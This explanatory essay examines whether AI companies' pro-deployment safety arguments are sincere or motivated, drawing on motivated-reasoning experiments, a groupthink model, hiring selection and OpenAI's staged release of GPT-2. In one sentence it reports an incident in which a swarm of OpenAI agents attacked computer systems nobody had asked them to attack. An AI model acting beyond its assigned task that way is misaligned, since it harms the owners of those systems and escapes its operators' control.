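# Telling sincere safety reasoning from motivated justification in AI labs

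## Safety arguments for releasing AI, and how motive bears on them

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models in existence. Leaders of both companies have written that this technology could end in catastrophe. To explain why they build it anyway, they offer pro-deployment safety arguments, which are claims that building or releasing AI sooner makes the outcome safer than holding back would. Of the several such arguments, some could be sound even if others are not, but each would justify what a company already has commercial reasons to do.

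That overlap doesn't prove bad faith, since people sometimes profit from believing true things. But it leaves legislators, journalists and prospective employees to decide how much weight to give these arguments, and much of the relevant evidence (test results, unreleased models, disagreements among staff) is inside the companies.

### What the companies argue

OpenAI's best-known argument is for iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of increasingly capable models so that developers and society can learn from each one. Sam Altman, the chief executive, made the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), which defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman wrote that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to see what the systems do, adapt the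 economy and write rules while the stakes are still fairly low. On this view, a developer that released nothing would have to plan without that experience and might get only one chance to get it right. The argument depends on progress being continuous, so that lessons from today's model still apply to tomorrow's, and OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) states this premise explicitly. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman called iterative deployment one of the most important things the company had figured out.

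A compute overhang is existing computing power that nobody yet uses for AI and that would allow a sudden jump in capability once somebody did. Altman's 2023 post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also argues that if AGI comes soon, this overhang will be smaller, so the step from the first AGI to more powerful successors will probably be slower and leave more time to work out safety by experiment. A similar forum post, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, adds that time during that step is worth more than time before it, which would justify starting earlier with less time to prepare.

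Anthropic has argued more from the needs of research. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons why safety researchers need frontier models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers have to see how safety properties change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likened alignment work on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

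Another argument is that it matters who builds AI. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its model to have, Anthropic calls its own position a "calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Amodei adds that not building the technology may place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. The argument rests on a view of risk that Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. On this view, the danger from AI depends on how carefully a developer trains a model, what safeguards it adds and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. If so, putting a careful developer in the place of a careless one reduces the risk.

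Amodei also argues that a leading company can push its rivals to act more responsibly, which he calls a "race to the top". He says many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. He sees similar effects among customers and in the press. He also admits that a company has more of this influence when it is in the lead, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

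Most of these arguments come with a condition that shows what would have to happen for their holders to change their minds. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, and it named the acceleration of an unsafe race as one such harm. The bet in *Claude's Constitution* holds only if powerful AI is coming regardless. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. None of the three conditions includes a number or a date, so each company decides for itself whether its condition has been met.

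### Three explanations for the same words

A chief executive might tell a parliamentary committee that a careful company should lead because its rivals will not stop. At least three states of mind could explain that statement.

The executive may hold the argument on the merits, believing it because of the evidence and being ready to drop it if the evidence changed, whatever the consequences. Such an executive would reconsider whether the company should exist if it emerged that its presence was speeding up its rivals. Or the executive may have reached the belief by motivated reasoning, which is sincere but biased, usually without the reasoner noticing, towards the conclusion the reasoner would like to reach. The bias shows only in how the executive handles evidence, for instance by accepting every report that rivals are racing and finding fault with every report that they might agree to slow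 down. Or the executive may be offering a strategic justification, which is an argument made for its effect on others by someone who either does not believe it or does not care whether it is true.

Belief and financial interest would line up inside an AI company even if nobody's reasoning were biased, because people who think a careful company should be at the frontier go and found one, while people who think nobody should build the technology find other work. Amodei's account of his own career roughly fits this pattern, since he was researching AI risk in 2016, well before Anthropic existed. An autobiography by an interested party is weak evidence, but the 2016 research is public and supports the claim that the worry about risk came before the company. It is weaker evidence about whether founding a company was the right response to that worry.

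Both explanations can be true of the same person. Somebody can join a company out of conviction and then acquire shares in it, which adds a financial motive to keep that conviction. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who moved from the grant-maker to the AI company, planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the equity lose value, but still recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". One reader asked why he would take any equity in a job that might require him to judge further training or deployment unsafe. Anthropic made a smaller concession in 2023, when it wrote that its expectation of very rapid progress might reflect a bias from its own work on AI. Such admissions count slightly in favour of those who make them, but a person can describe a bias accurately and still have it.

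People in one company can also differ. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in *How we think about safety and alignment*. He read the post as favouring a model's release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, quite a different reading from that of the people who published it. "OpenAI believes" means what the people with authority over the text agreed to print, and all three attitudes may exist among the staff.

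The companies' recent changes of position are just as open to interpretation. In September 2026 Amodei called on developers to improve their models more slowly. He cited AI's growing part in building its own successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He kept the premise about frontier research but used it to argue for slowing down, reasoning that because current models are at last worth studying, extra time to study them is worth having. The same month, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed shared international standards for when development should slow or stop (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026).

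People who held the older arguments on their merits would behave this way once the evidence changed. Yet Amodei also remarks that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do the safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, and a company near the front has its own reasons to favor a rule that keeps every company in its current position. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, also still makes the case for building. It calls for limits on superintelligence but says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

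### Why motive does not settle truth

Rejecting a claim because of its source, without examining the reasons for it, is the genetic fallacy. A locksmith who tells you that your lock is weak wants to sell you a better one, but the lock may still be weak. Similarly, whether the overhang argument is right depends on how chip supply and training methods develop, not on what Altman hoped to gain when he wrote it.

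A company's motives do not determine whether its safety argument is correct. A sincere company could be wrong about iterative deployment and do great harm. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) treats motive and correctness as separate questions. He credits Anthropic with bold stands, some of which required substantial sacrifice, but thinks a company can be the best available option and still do less than the situation requires. In his view, how favorably Anthropic should be judged depends largely on how hard the safety problem is, which cannot be learned from evidence of the company's sincerity.

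An outsider who can check the reasons for releasing a model can ignore the speaker's motive, but usually outsiders can check only some of them. Anyone can examine the logic of iterative deployment, while very few people can examine the unpublished tests behind a claim that a particular model is safe enough to release. Outsiders have to take the speaker's word for claims like that, and how much they should trust it depends heavily on whether the speaker would have said the same thing if the tests had gone badly.

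Motive can also be part of the argument itself. The claim that a careful developer should lead assumes that the developer is careful and will hold a model back when it ought to. If the company's leaders would always find a reason to go ahead, that premise is false and the argument fails. Asking about their motives is not a fallacy here, because the company has offered its own character as a reason. The race-to-the-top argument also depends on a premise about the developer, since rivals can copy a high standard only if the leader keeps one.

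### How much a statement or an act is worth

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Soon after Altman's 2023 post, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, asked readers to imagine a similar text from the oil company ExxonMobil. The imagined company declares that preventing climate change is its core value, reports long talks with the leading environmentalists, and promises to do everything they want once climate change starts to be a real threat. Because the promise applies only later, the company can carry on its oil business in the meantime. It could therefore publish the statement whether or not it was sincere.

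A costly signal is an act or pledge that would require someone who did not mean it to give up too much. Signals vary in how well they separate sincere from insincere actors, and the likelihood ratio measures this. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Multiplying your earlier odds for the first explanation by this ratio gives the odds you should assign it now.

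The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Here, a speaker is "sincere" if they hold a safety argument on the merits, and "motivated" if either of the other two explanations applies. Suppose 90% of sincere speakers would publish a statement that safety comes first, and 95% of motivated speakers would, because they have more need to reassure people. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.95, or about 0.95. A reader who began at even odds now puts the chance of sincerity at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95), or about 49%, so the statement has barely changed their estimate. Suppose instead that the speaker does something that 60% of sincere speakers and 15% of motivated ones would do, such as delaying a finished product for several months. The ratio is then 4, and even odds rise to four to one, or an 80% chance of sincerity.

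| What the reader observes | Sincere speakers | Motivated speakers | Likelihood ratio | Chance of sincerity, from even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The speaker makes the statement | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 49% |
| The speaker performs the act | 60% | 15% | 4 | 80% |
| The speaker could perform the act and does not | 40% | 85% | 0.47 | 32% |

If an act would count in a company's favour, its absence (the bottom row) has to count against the company. Here the absence counts for less than the act would, because 40% of sincere speakers would not have performed it either. A sceptic who began with a 10% estimate that the company was sincere would reach only about 31% after seeing the act, so two people can agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about the company.

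In October 2026 Amodei answered a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one was to keep the company's Mythos-class models from general release between February and June, until it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Costly acts like this deserve more weight than any mission statement. But multiplying nine likelihood ratios together, as if the decisions were independent signals, would be a mistake, because Amodei chose the list, and a company that makes hundreds of decisions a year could probably find nine expensive ones whatever its motives. A reader would also want to know when Anthropic could have accepted a commercial loss for safety and did not. And on Amodei's own account of the race to the top, a reputation for caution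 attracts recruits, which offsets part of the cost.

Costly acts count most heavily against strategic justification, because a speaker who does not believe an argument has little reason to lose money over it. They are weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, because a motivated reasoner does believe the argument, and people often accept losses for what they believe. The speaker's response to unwelcome evidence is more useful for telling motivated reasoning from a view held on the merits.

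### Critics have incentives too

People who warn against AI companies also have interests at stake. Advocacy groups raise money from donors who share their fears. A writer who has predicted disaster for years has a reputation tied to that prediction, and alarming posts attract more readers than measured ones. Former employees may have a grievance, own shares, or plan to start a rival firm. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices on AI risk rose to the top, often through sensationalist social media accounts, and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Amodei has his own interest in that dispute, but this doesn't make his complaint wrong.

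Equity in a successful AI company can be worth far more than a career's salary at a charity, which is a fair reason to scrutinize the companies more closely. But money isn't the only thing that biases reasoning. The wish to keep friends' respect, or to have been right all along, affects critics and executives alike. Amodei notes that Anthropic's warnings about risk have drawn accusations of hype and attempted regulatory capture, so the company is accused both of playing down the danger to sell its products and of exaggerating it to keep competitors out. An accusation that could be made whatever the company said has a likelihood ratio of about one, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the company is sincere.

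What can shift the odds is conduct that would differ from one explanation to another, and the same questions apply to a company, a critic or a regulator:

- Did the things that the argument predicted come true, and did its holders take notice when they did not?
- Does a stated position survive when holding it becomes more expensive, or disappear when it stops being useful (the cost-change test, which the journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, applied to the overhang argument)?
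- Did the speaker keep a promise once keeping it meant losing ground to others?
- Does work that carries the name of safety make anything safer, or does it merely look that way?
- What did people with access to the inside evidence do, especially when speaking up or leaving could cost them money?
- Did the organisation ask legislators in private for the rules that it favoured in public?
- What revenue, lead or influence did it give up, and would someone who did not mean it have done the same?
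- Did its leaders write to one another what they told everybody else?

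## How a belief that suits a company takes hold inside it

The belief that building AI makes it safer can take hold in an AI company without anyone ordering the staff to believe it. Some people reason their way to it because they want it to be true. Colleagues can make it harder for one another to face bad news. The company may also end up employing people who already held the belief, which doesn't require anyone to have reasoned badly.

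### Reasoning towards a conclusion

The psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed a large body of experiments in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) and argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a plausible case for it. They search their memory for facts and rules that favour the conclusion, then assemble them into an argument they think would persuade a neutral observer. They accept the conclusion if the argument holds together, and often give it up if it doesn't. The search seems fair to them because they don't notice which memories they never looked for.

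In one study Kunda describes, experimenters led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. The first group was quicker to recall introverted episodes from their own lives. The effect had limits, since extraverts in a related study still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait the experimenters had praised.

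This process depends on good arguments, so a strong case for iterative deployment does not show that its holders reached it impartially. People who are skilled at building arguments may even find it easier to believe what suits them, and vague terms make it easier still. Kunda reports that people are more likely to rate themselves above average on traits that can be defined in several ways, and that this tendency weakens when experimenters supply a definition. "Careful developer" and "unsafe race" can also be defined in several ways, and the conditions that OpenAI and Anthropic attach to their arguments contain no numbers that would narrow the definitions.

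Critics in the 1970s argued that people in experiments like these might draw flattering conclusions because their earlier beliefs made those conclusions likely, not because of motive. The same doubt applies to anyone who chose their side. A lawyer who is confident in her case may have become confident after taking it, or she may have taken it because she already was. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to assign sides at random.

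Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in a dispute over a road accident. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence, and the plaintiff wanted $100,000. Each student first guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same file, and was rewarded for guessing well. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in pretend legal fees, and the outcome counted towards their course grades.

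The judge had awarded $30,560. In the 26 pairs who negotiated without further instructions, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, where the students first had to write down the weaknesses of their own case, the gap was $4,676 and 4% failed to settle.

In the researchers' earlier work, telling participants about the bias changed neither its size nor the rate of settlement. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

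The result also depended on when students learned their role. Lecture notes by the economist David Autor, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe a 1995 version of the experiment in which some students learned their role before reading the file and others only after reading it and making their guesses. Knowing the role first made deadlock more common. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the study and got largely the same results. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, concluded from the whole series of experiments that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. This suggests that an employee who first studies the evidence on AI risk after joining an AI company is in a worse position to judge it fairly than one who studied it beforehand.

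The participants were students playing a role for an afternoon, although Babcock and colleagues cite signs of the same bias in professional negotiators. The students also learned what the judge had decided, whereas someone who decides that a model is safe enough to release may wait years to find out whether they were right.

### Denial that spreads among colleagues

Kunda's account concerns one mind at a time. The economist Roland Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, asked when one person's refusal to face bad news makes colleagues more likely to refuse too. In his model, the members of a team all see the same news about a joint project. The news is good with probability *q* and otherwise bad. After bad news each member either accepts it ("realism") or puts it out of mind ("denial"), and then decides whether to keep working, at a personal cost *c*. Member *i* eventually receives

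*U*ᵢ = θ[α*e*ᵢ + (1 − α)*e*₋ᵢ]

Here *e*ᵢ is 1 if the member works and 0 if not, and *e*₋ᵢ is the average effort of everyone else. A share α of the member's outcome depends on their own work, and the remaining 1 − α depends on their colleagues' work. θ is the project's value relative to the alternative course of action, and it equals θ_H after good news and θ_L after bad news.

People also enjoy or dread their prospects in advance, and *s* is the weight on these feelings in the model. Denial is attractive because it replaces dread with hope, but it also keeps people working when they ought to stop.

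Whether denial spreads depends on the sign of θ_L. If θ_L is positive, colleagues who ignore bad news and keep working still do everyone some good, which makes the news less grim and easier to accept. If θ_L is negative, their continued work does harm. Accepting the news then means accepting that harm too, so denial becomes more tempting. Bénabou calls this the Mutually Assured Delusion principle.

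In an invented example, the project is worth 10 after good news and −10 after bad news, and good news is 80% likely. Each member's outcome depends 20% on their own work and 80% on their colleagues'. The effort of working subtracts 1 from a member's payoff, and *s* is 0.25. For simplicity, the example leaves out discounting and any effort that denial itself takes.

| After bad news | Colleagues face it | Colleagues deny it |
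| --- | --- | --- |
| Prospects, to a member who faces it | 0 | −8 |
| Prospects, to a member who denies it | 10 | 6 |
| Improvement in outlook from denial | 10 | 14 |
| Value of that improvement (× 0.25) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Cost of working on regardless | 3 | 3 |

The −8 is the 80% of the project's −10 that comes from everyone else still pursuing it. The 6 is lower than 10 because people in a team that always remembers good news know that such a memory proves little, so they fall back on the original odds, which give 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10). The 3 that a member loses through denial is the effort of 1 plus the 2 points of harm that their own work does to them. Denial gains a member only 2.5 among realists, so each stays realistic, but it gains 3.5 among deniers, so each joins in. The same people with the same news can therefore settle into either state, and once the results arrive, each is 11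 points worse off if the team settled into denial.

A team can settle into either state, for some middle range of *s*, when

(1 − *q*)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

The right-hand side is the harm that colleagues' denial does to a member. It has to exceed the left-hand side, which reflects the ordinary temptation to think well of the project. In the example, the left-hand side is 4 and the right-hand side is 8, and *s* ranges from about 0.21 to 0.30.

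Bénabou also applies the rule to managers and workers. Workers can lose their jobs if their manager loses touch with reality, but an overly hopeful worker does the manager little harm. The workers' temptation to ignore bad news therefore depends heavily on how the manager treats it, while the manager's depends little on the workers. If the imbalance is large enough, workers adopt their manager's denial or realism without being ordered to or fearing punishment.

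Bénabou expects collective denial in enterprises that use new, complex technology and are usually profitable but carry a small chance of disaster, especially where people cannot easily get out. An AI company may fit this description. Its researchers can change jobs, but that would not protect them from a catastrophe, and Bénabou counts large shared problems such as global warming as cases with no exit. In a big company, each person's outcome also depends almost entirely on what other people do.

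It is harder to tell whether θ_L is negative. The model measures value against the alternative, and AI companies often argue that the alternative is worse because a careless rival would take their place. An employee who accepts this thinks the work is worth continuing even after bad news about the technology. For that employee, θ_L is positive, it is good that colleagues carry on, and the model predicts no contagion. Such a person can acknowledge the danger and keep working, as many people at these companies appear to do.

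Denial is more likely to spread among employees when news undermines the company's reason for being in the race, such as evidence that its presence is speeding up its rivals or that its safeguards are no better than theirs. If that news is true, everyone who carries on the work is doing harm, which gives each employee a reason not to dwell on it. A company may therefore talk frankly about extinction while its staff are less frank about whether it should be in the race.

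This is still a theory. Bénabou knew of no formal study of motivated belief across a whole firm and relied on case histories and indirect evidence. One study he cites, by Cheng and colleagues (2012), found that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the housing bubble than lawyers or analysts outside the business, and slower to sell as prices fell. They would probably not have done that with their own money if they had known that what they were selling was worthless.

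### A company of responsible people

In *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, Vojta Kovarik gives the deliberately crude example of an AI company that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. A company that cared only about money would take the 10% chance, because the end of the world is no worse for its finances than bankruptcy. Kovarik argues that it could do so even if every employee would rather lose the market share.

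Hiring alone might be enough to establish a belief that suits the company. Imagine 1,000 qualified engineers whose honest estimates of a risk average 10%, which is the true figure, and suppose that 200 of them estimate it at below 2%. If only those 200 join, the whole staff will sincerely believe that the risk is small. Their average estimate will be less than a fifth of the true figure, even though none of them has distorted the evidence. This can happen without the company asking about risk in interviews, because engineers with higher estimates may never apply.

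Other ordinary practices have the same effect. Managers promote people whose work plainly helps the business, so people with authority tend to have priorities that suit the company. If recognising a danger requires three facts and three separate teams know one each, nobody recognises it. An employee who objects and leaves may accomplish little if the company can hire someone who will comply, so staying quiet can seem reasonable to each employee even when most of them object. Kovarik says that these mechanisms require no plot and play some part in real AI companies, but does not claim to know which matter most, or whether pressures towards responsible behaviour outweigh them.

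An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao replied with guesses about which of these mechanisms operate there. Leogao called selective hiring "very real", since many people who fear that AI could cause human extinction refuse to join, and many who care a lot become stressed and leave. Leogao also thought that promotion and resources go to work that is obviously useful to the company, and that safety research gets a large boost if it also improves the product or prevents an embarrassing failure. Leogao doubted that compartmentalised information explains much, because OpenAI has not often restricted information internally and, even where it has, few people's worries about extinction would depend on it. Leogao thought most colleagues have no strong beliefs about extinction because for them the job is just a job. This is a useful check on all the theories here, because people who have never thought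 hard about an argument have no need to deceive themselves about it.

Another reader noted that employees at many AI companies believe their own employer would use power better than whichever company replaced it. They cannot all be right, and sincerity does not show which of them are wrong.

Companies can also try to select for conscience. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop* on a "culture interview" at Anthropic. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers get suggested questions but not a full script. Two former employees said the question was added later, and according to posts on the anonymous workplace site Blind, interviewers were asking it by 2025. One source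 said Amodei has wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

Anthropic can fairly present this question as a screen for integrity. A company that may one day have to stop needs staff who would not revolt to save their shares, and hiring such people works against the kind of selection that Kovarik describes. But the question concerns a case in which the company itself decides to stop, so it tests whether employees would follow their leaders at great personal cost. It does not test whether employees would oppose leaders who wanted to continue when the employees thought it unsafe. A very loyal person could answer the question perfectly and still go along with those leaders.

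The answers may also be poor evidence of what candidates believe. A candidate owns no shares in the company yet, and Axios, citing Bloomberg, reports that some applicants to AI companies pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. One person wrote on Blind that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy to see the stock go to zero, and thought the answer had hurt their chances. If interviewers do mark people down for this, they may be rejecting some candid applicants and accepting some who merely know what to say. Axios does not report how much the answer affects who gets a job, so both readings remain possible.

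### People who join because they are worried

Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic is evidence that AI companies also hire people who worry about the technology. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that it destroys humanity's future in double digits. He wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He took the job anyway, to help design Claude's character.

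His defence was that a frontier company can do some things better than outsiders can, such as share credible evidence of danger, test safety methods on the strongest models and support regulation with an insider's authority. He thought Anthropic was likely enough to do these things that their expected benefit outweighed the harm of its part in speeding up the race, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. He also thought his own work could do good even if the company as a whole did harm. He was wary of any justification that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing at crippling commercial cost.

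Carlsmith expected the job to put pressure on what he said and what he thought. He agreed with the company beforehand that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. If he found that he could no longer write as he wished, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He had also published his main views before he joined, much like the participants in the 1995 experiment who read the file before they learned their roles, and he planned to stay in contact with people who disagreed with his new colleagues. But he declined to promise that his views would not move towards those of his colleagues, since he might learn something from them. That is reasonable, but if his views do move, outsiders will struggle to tell whether he learned something or merely fitted in.

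He also worried that joining would lend the company more trust than he intended, which was partly why he published the post. He told a critic that he would accept equity for now and keep the decision under review. He cited the good that donations could do, his own freedom, and his family.

An Anthropic employee in that discussion thought that friends, status and the wish not to hurt people's feelings distorted judgment far more than equity did. The employee had never noticed the value of their shares affecting them when they argued internally for costly measures. Another reader answered that people do not notice everything that influences them. In the negotiation experiments, students who knew about the bias still exempted themselves from it, which supports that reader. But the employee may be right that the social pressures are larger, in which case giving up equity would remove only a small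 part of the problem.

Anthropic hired Carlsmith after he had publicly described his fears about AI, so its hiring does not exclude everyone who thinks AI is dangerous. Selection can still favor the narrower belief that joining is better than staying out, because people who are as frightened as Carlsmith but think it wrong to work at an AI company do not apply. A company's employees can therefore be worried about AI and still nearly all agree that the company should exist.

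### What sincere staff are evidence of

If selection is strong, most of a company's staff will sincerely believe its safety argument whether or not it is true. Their belief is then almost no evidence about the argument, with a likelihood ratio of about one. Interviewing more of them does not help much, because they all went through the same selection.

Sincerity counts as evidence against strategic justification, at least for the people whose sincerity an outsider could judge. A journalist who finds conviction at every level of a company has good reason to doubt that the staff are knowingly repeating a cover story, but has learned less about the few executives who approve its public statements.

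Changes of mind are more informative than settled beliefs, because selection in who joins cannot explain them. Someone who joined as a sceptic and became a believer, or who joined as a believer and resigned, was responding to something after they arrived. That may have been evidence or the influence of the people around them. A record of what they thought beforehand, like Carlsmith's, at least lets outsiders see what changed.

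The same sorting affects the critics. Each time a researcher finds a company's argument persuasive and goes to work there, the group that remains outside becomes more uniformly opposed, even if nobody in it has learned anything.

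## GPT-2's staged release and the case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's case for releasing models step by step includes predictions, which outsiders can compare with what happened. The evidence begins in 2019, when the company released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months. In 2024 OpenAI described that decision as an early example of its present approach, but in 2025 it described it as the product of a view of AI that it had given up.

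### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could write several fairly coherent paragraphs in many styles. *Better language models and their implications*, which OpenAI published on 14 February 2019, announced that the company was withholding the full model over "concerns about malicious applications" and releasing a much smaller one. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce phishing emails or deceptive and abusive text in bulk. It also wanted researchers to discuss when they should hold back their work, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI did not announce its plan to release the rest in stages until May.

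The sizes below count parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

| 2019 | Version released | Published with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | Research paper |
| May | 355 million | Samples from larger versions, a first detection tool |
| August | 774 million | Early results from research partners |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | A stronger detection tool |

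Many machine-learning researchers called the February decision a publicity stunt and said it made the work harder to verify, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it.

In August OpenAI reported a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. By November the Cornell team had scored three versions for credibility out of 10. The 355-million version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final gain of 0.19 as a reason to release the full model. *All the News that’s Fit to Fabricate* (2020) explains in its methods appendix that the team surveyed readers of the three versions on different dates, so some of that difference may come from who happened to answer. Judging a model by how little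 it adds to the previous one could also let a developer reach a dangerous model through a series of steps that each looked harmless.

OpenAI's best detection tool caught about 95% of the full model's text, missing about fifty in every thousand machine-written texts. In August the company had estimated that a working system would need to catch 99.9% or more, missing at most one in a thousand. OpenAI concluded that detection software would need to be supplemented with human judgment and data about where a text came from.

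Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda, by doing so themselves for four ideologies. Outside such research, OpenAI found some talk of using the model for spam and phishing but "no strong evidence of misuse". This is limited reassurance, because a developer cannot see what people do with a model they have downloaded. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

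Holding the model back also gave less protection as the year went on. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

### From one model in stages to a series of models

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a much more capable successor, in a different way. It kept the model on its own computers and let developers use it through an API, which lets other software send requests and receive answers. OpenAI (2024) recalled that two of the reasons it had given were that selling access would help pay for research, safety and policy work, and that it could restrict access if people misused the model. With GPT-2 in 2019, the company could decline to release the next version at each stage, but it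 could not restrict access to versions it had already released.

The API made release both reversible and profitable. GPT-2's stages had applied to a single finished model, and OpenAI withheld the largest version while people studied the smaller ones. Under iterative deployment, the stages are successive products, each of which may be the company's best at the time, so a developer can follow this approach without ever holding back a finished model for months. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that OpenAI's 2025 statement did not mention staged deployment. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Fortune that the company had not made the case that its new standards were better than its earlier ones.

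In a 2024 submission to a US government agency studying openly released models, OpenAI presented all this as one continuous story. It said it had released GPT-2 in stages to give people time to assess it, and that seeing no significant misuse had given it the confidence to release the rest. It wrote that both product releases and open releases had shown the benefits of iterative deployment "over and over again".

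### The 2025 retelling

A year later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* used GPT-2 as an example of the opposite approach. OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. If a jump is coming, the only way to prepare is to practice by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI said this was why it had at first withheld GPT-2. It now expected continuous progress, which is the premise of iterative deployment.

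Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release, objected within days. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025) quotes him saying the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step, and many security experts had thanked it for its caution. He said none of this depended on expecting a sudden jump.

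He also granted that releasing the full model at once would probably have been fine, but said this did not make it responsible given what people knew in 2019. If, for illustration, the full model had a 10% chance of causing serious harm in early 2019, caution might well have been justified, even though nine times out of ten no serious harm would have followed and the caution would have looked foolish. The absence of serious harm is therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI was right to wait.

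OpenAI's best reply starts with its conduct in November 2019. Larger models were available by then, so the staged plan can hardly have been a response to GPT-2's dangers alone. OpenAI said it wanted a test case for "developers of future powerful models", which is very close to describing a rehearsal. The staged plan also came three months after the decision to withhold, so "initially didn't release" is accurate for February. Brundage can speak for the discussions he took part in, but some of his colleagues may have been thinking of a sudden jump.

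On the main point, though, Brundage has the better evidence. People who expect gradual progress have just as much reason to rehearse, and OpenAI described gradual change in its 2019 posts, predicting that the problems of large models would grow over time and that misuse would become more likely as text became more coherent. The company's 2024 account also agrees with his.

OpenAI seems to have softened the passage soon after publishing it. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version that lacks the word "initially" and calls the caution "disproportionate", the word Brundage challenged. OpenAI does not appear to have explained the change and did not respond to Fortune's questions about the dispute.

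### Checking the argument's predictions

Brundage was defending iterative deployment, so the dispute over GPT-2 leaves open whether the argument is right. It makes three predictions that can be checked:

- Use reveals faults that internal tests miss.
- Harms appear while they are still small.
- Society adapts between one release and the next.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 gave early support to the claim about hidden faults. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (Brundage et al., 2022) reports that the company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and had limited the length of GPT-3's answers to make long misleading articles harder to produce. A trial then showed that the limit had little effect on rule-breaking. Meanwhile, the company had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse the model, often in ways it had not expected to be common, such as advertising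 dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. A laboratory test probably could not have measured what strangers would want from the model.

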